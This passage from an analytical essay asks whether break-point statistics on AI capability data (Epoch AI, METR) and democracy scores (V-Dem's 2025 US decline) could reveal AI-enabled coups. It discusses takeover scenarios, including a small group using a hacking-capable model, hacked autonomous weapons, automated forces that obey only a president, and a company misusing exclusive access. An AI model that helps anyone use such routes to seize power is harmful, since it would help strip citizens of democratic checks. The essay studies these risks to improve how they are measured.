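Capability is the easiest stage to measure, and the research organisation Epoch AI has already tested it for a break, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* fits two joined straight lines to the best index score achieved by each date between December 2021 and December 2025. Of 5,000 possible dates for the join, 8 April 2024 fits best. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and 15.5 afterwards, 1.85 times as fast (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 3.1). The interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the Bayes factor in favour of a break is 5.7.

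The dataset covers 149 models, but the lines are fitted only to the 17 that set a new record, so the evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset implies. The published measures of fit imply a test statistic of about 9.1, almost exactly Andrews's threshold for a search that excludes the first and last tenth of the series. This comparison is rough because Andrews did not derive that threshold for a bend in a short trend. The break may also partly reflect the end of a pause, since the best score rose from 109 in December 2021 to 126 with GPT-4 in March 2023, then gained less than two points in the next 13 months. Epoch AI warns that the earliest scores are very uncertain.

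A smooth acceleration could produce much the same data as a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of four capability measures and tested how well each predicted the later part. Three measures had accelerated. A separate, steeper line for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, fit best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. Those three measures draw mostly on mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of machine-learning problems that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

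The evaluation group METR tracks a different quantity, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds new results irregularly and omits some important models. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Once models pass the limit of a test, the series can flatten or jump for reasons unrelated to the models.

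METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

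Those evaluators studied a single company, with internal data and about fifteen staff interviews, and they still had to guess how much of the change was due to AI and how much to other causes. Anyone trying to do the same for a change in coup rates would have far less evidence.

The capability record also contains too many possible dates for a break. Researchers could match a political break to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Epoch AI's break in April 2024, the acceleration at Anthropic after October 2025 or the restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. A political break at a random moment between January 2022 and December 2026 would have about a 70 per cent chance of falling within six months of at least one of those dates. Such a match is therefore almost worthless as evidence unless the researcher chose the date beforehand.

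### What Claude Mythos changes

The forum essay on Claude Mythos is an example of inferring a political risk from an AI capability. Mythos can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The essay argues that a coup would therefore need fewer people, because a small group with such a model could disrupt important systems at a decisive moment. Anthropic limited access and let selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, strengthen their defences first. The essay supports that precaution but raises the concern that it lets one company decide who receives protection.

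The argument is reasonable, but a coup would need several things besides the capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50 per cent chance that AI with the necessary skills will exist in a given period, a 20 per cent chance that people willing to misuse it will then get hold of it, and a 30 per cent chance that the defences will then fail. The chance of all three is 3 per cent. Learning that the skills already exist doubles that chance to 6 per cent. If early access for defenders halves the chance that the defences fail, the overall chance falls back to 3 per cent.

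Hacking autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis, one of the routes the essay considers most seriously, also depends on armed forces having deployed such weapons widely, and Mythos does not make that deployment more likely.

How much a reader should update on a new AI capability depends on what they expected. The capability is evidence of a higher hazard only if it was more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives. Narayanan and Kapoor have already said that faster progress in capabilities would not change their forecast, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1. Someone who believed that strong hacking ability was decades away, and that its absence was the main obstacle to an AI-enabled coup, should update much more.

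Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Mythos, which is good evidence that AI is finding flaws at scale outside the laboratory. But a disclosed flaw is usually one that somebody wants to fix, so the spike could come before either a safer period or a more dangerous one.

### Deployment, cooperation and access

Deployment is closer to the political hazard and much harder to observe. Procurement contracts and defence budgets give some indication, but a government can buy a system and never use it, or use it in secret. A useful series would record who can give the systems orders and who can stop them, because the amount of automation doesn't measure the danger by itself. A thousand drones with a thousand operators who can refuse an order are less dangerous than fifty that only the president controls.

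Staff numbers are an unreliable substitute. They should fall if AI replaces officials, but they also fall for other reasons. *Democracy Report 2026*, V-Dem's annual survey, reports that more than 300,000 employees left the American federal government in 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The cause was a campaign of layoffs and voluntary departures, but a researcher who saw only the totals could have mistaken it for automation.

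The number of people a plot needs is central to the AI argument, but nobody appears to track it. If each participant independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or informing on the others, a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6 per cent chance of holding together, compared with 36 per cent for one that needs 20 and 77 per cent for one that needs five. The number would be worth tracking because, in this example, most of the increase in risk happens well before one person can act alone.

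In reality the participants' choices are linked, because soldiers tend to join whoever they expect to win. A large plot can therefore hold together better than the calculation implies. Court records from failed attempts could show how many people took part, but would probably overstate how many a plot needs, because small plots are less likely to leak.

Access is easier to measure for models that companies have released. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025, a little over three months after OpenAI's o3 passed that level. By the end of the year, no open model had scored higher, and the best closed model had reached 154.0. At a rate of 15.5 points a year, that gap is almost seven months of progress. The lag is shortest just after a strong open release and grows until the next one, so a rise from three months to seven does not by itself show that power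 is becoming more concentrated.

The most important gap for exclusive access is between the models that companies have released and those they keep to themselves. Outsiders can measure it only with the companies' permission. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information could help other developers, is plausible, but a company planning to misuse its lead could give the same reason.

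### The American decline in 2025

Democracy scores come out every year for almost every country, so they can show a change long before a breakdown. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, covers the quality of elections, political freedoms, checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law. The American score fell by 24 per cent in 2025, to 0.57, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem does not classify it as a liberal democracy.

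Nord and colleagues call the 2025 decline the largest one-year fall in an American series that begins in 1789. If the yearly changes came in random order, the chance that 2025 would hold the record would be 1 in 236. But with 179 countries and about a century of data for each, we would expect one or two to have their largest fall in any given year by chance. This objection is weaker for the United States, because anyone testing the AI hypothesis would have picked it in advance as a country to check. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that something changed there, though it is not yet clear what changed.

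The report's explanation is political. It describes a president who took over spending decisions that belong to Congress, removed officials who were not personally loyal, dismissed independent inspectors at 17 or more agencies and defied court orders, while a Congress controlled by his own party let him. The score for legislative checks fell from 0.86 to 0.61, and the score for judicial checks fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

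None of these steps requires AI, and some suggest that AI was not the cause, because a leader who screens officials for loyalty still depends on them. The American case resembles the gradual takeover in Venezuela that Davidson described.

The timing also favours the political explanation. The American score fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Donald Trump's first term, before modern chatbots existed. It then recovered to 0.79 by 2023, while AI was advancing quickly, and fell again around the start of his second term. Because AI advanced throughout, it cannot easily explain this pattern, though it could have made the latest fall faster. Nord and colleagues note that a decline of this size took Viktor Orbán more than four years in Hungary and Narendra Modi about a decade in India. But one unusually fast decline could have many causes, including a governing party that was ready to cooperate.

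Treisman's Polity model had put the American hazard of breakdown at 1 in 2,500 a year. The V-Dem result shows that a country with a very low estimated hazard can become much less democratic within a year. It does not directly refute Treisman's estimate, because losing liberal-democracy status is different from becoming an autocracy.

The worldwide decline began too early for recent AI to have started it. The index peaked in 2012 if every country counts equally, in 2003 if countries are weighted by population, and in 2000 if they are weighted by GDP. The GDP-weighted average also fell sharply in 2025, mainly because of the United States, so a change-point model fitted to it might place a worldwide break in 2025 even though the change happened largely in one country.

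The number of autocratizing countries was 45 in the previous year's report and 44 in this one, although AI capabilities were improving faster than before. The autocratizing countries include Nicaragua, Mali and the Central African Republic, which are unlikely to be early users of advanced AI in government. Denmark, Sweden and Norway, all quick to adopt digital technology, have the highest scores in the world. These comparisons are evidence against a large, immediate effect from general use of AI. They are less informative about an effect that depends on automated armies, which none of these countries has yet.

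### Whether the scores can be trusted

The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng question whether democracy has declined worldwide. They argue that measures requiring little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, changed little over the decade in which expert ratings fell. They suggest that the experts may have become harsher because of the amount of bad news about democracy. V-Dem researchers replied that such measures miss subtler ways of weakening an opposition, and that they found little sign of growing pessimism among their experts.

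The American case gives some support to both positions. The fall in 2025 was mostly on questions that require judgement, such as whether Congress would investigate the president, and would not have shown up in a count of lost elections. But the United States also fell 31 places relative to other countries, which raters becoming stricter about every country would not explain. They would have to have become harsher about the United States in particular. Some countable facts also support the raters' judgement. The president signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor subjects.

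The scoring calendar can create an apparent break even if the experts are unbiased. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the American election scores for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote. If the conditions for elections worsened steadily through 2025 and 2026, the index would show two years of change at once after the midterms, and a researcher could mistake a gradual decline for a sudden one. V-Dem also recalculates the whole dataset every year, so an estimated break date can move even if nothing new has happened.

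A rising score can also be misleading. Tunisia's electoral score improved when President Kais Saied restored elections after his self-coup of 2021, although most parties boycotted them and Nord and colleagues consider them designed to legitimise his rule. V-Dem's rules are cautious, so it identifies the end of an episode only in hindsight. The 2026 report was the first to date the end of Tunisia's improvement to 2023. A researcher watching for autocracies that have become harder to reverse would face a similar delay.

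Changes in data collection can have even larger effects. Tickle, Eckley and Fearnhead (2021), in *A computationally efficient, high-dimensional multiple changepoint procedure*, searched monthly counts of terrorist attacks in twelve regions from 1970 to 2017. Their method separates changes that affect a few regions from those that affect nearly all of them. One of the few widespread changes it found was in January 1998.

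A change in how the data were collected is enough to explain the break, without a worldwide shift in terrorism. Until the end of 1997, a private company recorded attacks as reports came in. Researchers added attacks from 1998 onward retrospectively, using a revised definition that covered more events overall. Tickle and colleagues also point out that the break falls close to the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland. Someone who did not know how the data were collected could have used that coincidence to build a convincing political explanation.

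They conclude that most of the widespread changes match changes in definitions or data collection, while the local ones tend to match political events. This is a problem for research on AI, because a technology that spread everywhere at once would also produce a widespread change. The pattern that would best support a global AI effect is therefore also usually a sign of a change in measurement.

AI could cause a break in the data without changing how often coups are attempted. If the people who compile coup datasets start using AI to search local news in many languages, they will find small attempts they would have missed before. The count would then rise in the same years that a researcher expected AI to make coups more common. Compilers could guard against this by coding several years with both the old and the new procedure and publishing both counts.

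### Separating AI from its rivals

As with the spread of radio, the most useful comparison is between countries that adopt AI in their security forces and administration at different times, but counts of breakdowns alone would rarely show whether AI caused a break. Suppose that 30 of the world's 87 democracies automate their security forces. They had three breakdowns in the ten years before and have nine in the ten years after, while the other 57 have nine in each period. The hazard has tripled in the first group and stayed level in the second, but the 95 per cent interval for the relative change runs from 0.6 to 15, so even a real tripling could look like chance after a decade.

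Scores offer more information. If 60 of V-Dem's 179 countries used AI heavily in government, and 21 of them were autocratizing, compared with 23 of the other 119, the shares would be 35 and 19 per cent. The interval for the difference would run from about 2 to 30 percentage points, so a single year of scores could reveal a large difference between the groups.

This comparison could not show that AI caused the difference, because governments that were already becoming more autocratic may be the ones that buy surveillance systems. V-Dem dates the start of each decline, so a researcher can check whether the decline or the purchase came first. Adoption dates that had little to do with domestic politics would be better still, for example if a foreign supplier was allowed to export to some countries earlier than to others. The comparison also assumes that one country's adoption does not affect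 its neighbours, which would be false if governments could use AI to interfere abroad.

Researchers can also examine each case for evidence of whether and how AI contributed, since rival explanations lead to different expectations. If AI enabled a takeover, machines should have done something that would otherwise have required people's cooperation. Researchers could ask whether soldiers or officials refused an order that an automated system then carried out, and how many people knew of the plan. Heavy use of AI for routine paperwork would not count, because clerks have never been much of an obstacle to a coup.

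| Evidence | AI made the seizure easier | A leader used older methods | The measurement changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After AI enters the institutions concerned, or a small group gains exclusive access | After a change of leader or governing party | When definitions, sources or raters change |
| Countries with little AI in government | Little change, unless foreign AI is involved | Change wherever such leaders govern | Change wherever the new procedure applies |
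| People who carry out the orders | Fewer, with machines in their place | Replaced by loyal people | No difference |
| Old and new coding of the same years | Both show the change | Both show the change | Only the new coding shows it |

The explanations can overlap. A president might use loyal officials to install AI systems that follow the president's orders. The political change would then come first, even though AI later made it harder to reverse.

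Writing predictions down in advance would stop researchers from choosing the most convenient date, country or index afterwards. A good prediction would follow from the AI hypothesis but not from rival explanations, and would specify the result that would count against the AI hypothesis. One example is that military coups will become rarer and incumbent takeovers more common in states whose automated forces obey the head of government, with no similar shift elsewhere.

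People can dispute whether a threshold has been crossed even when it was set in advance. Anthropic had defined an early warning threshold for the risks of automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. To limit such disputes, a political prediction would need an exact number, a named version of the dataset, and a judge who does not work for the government or company concerned.
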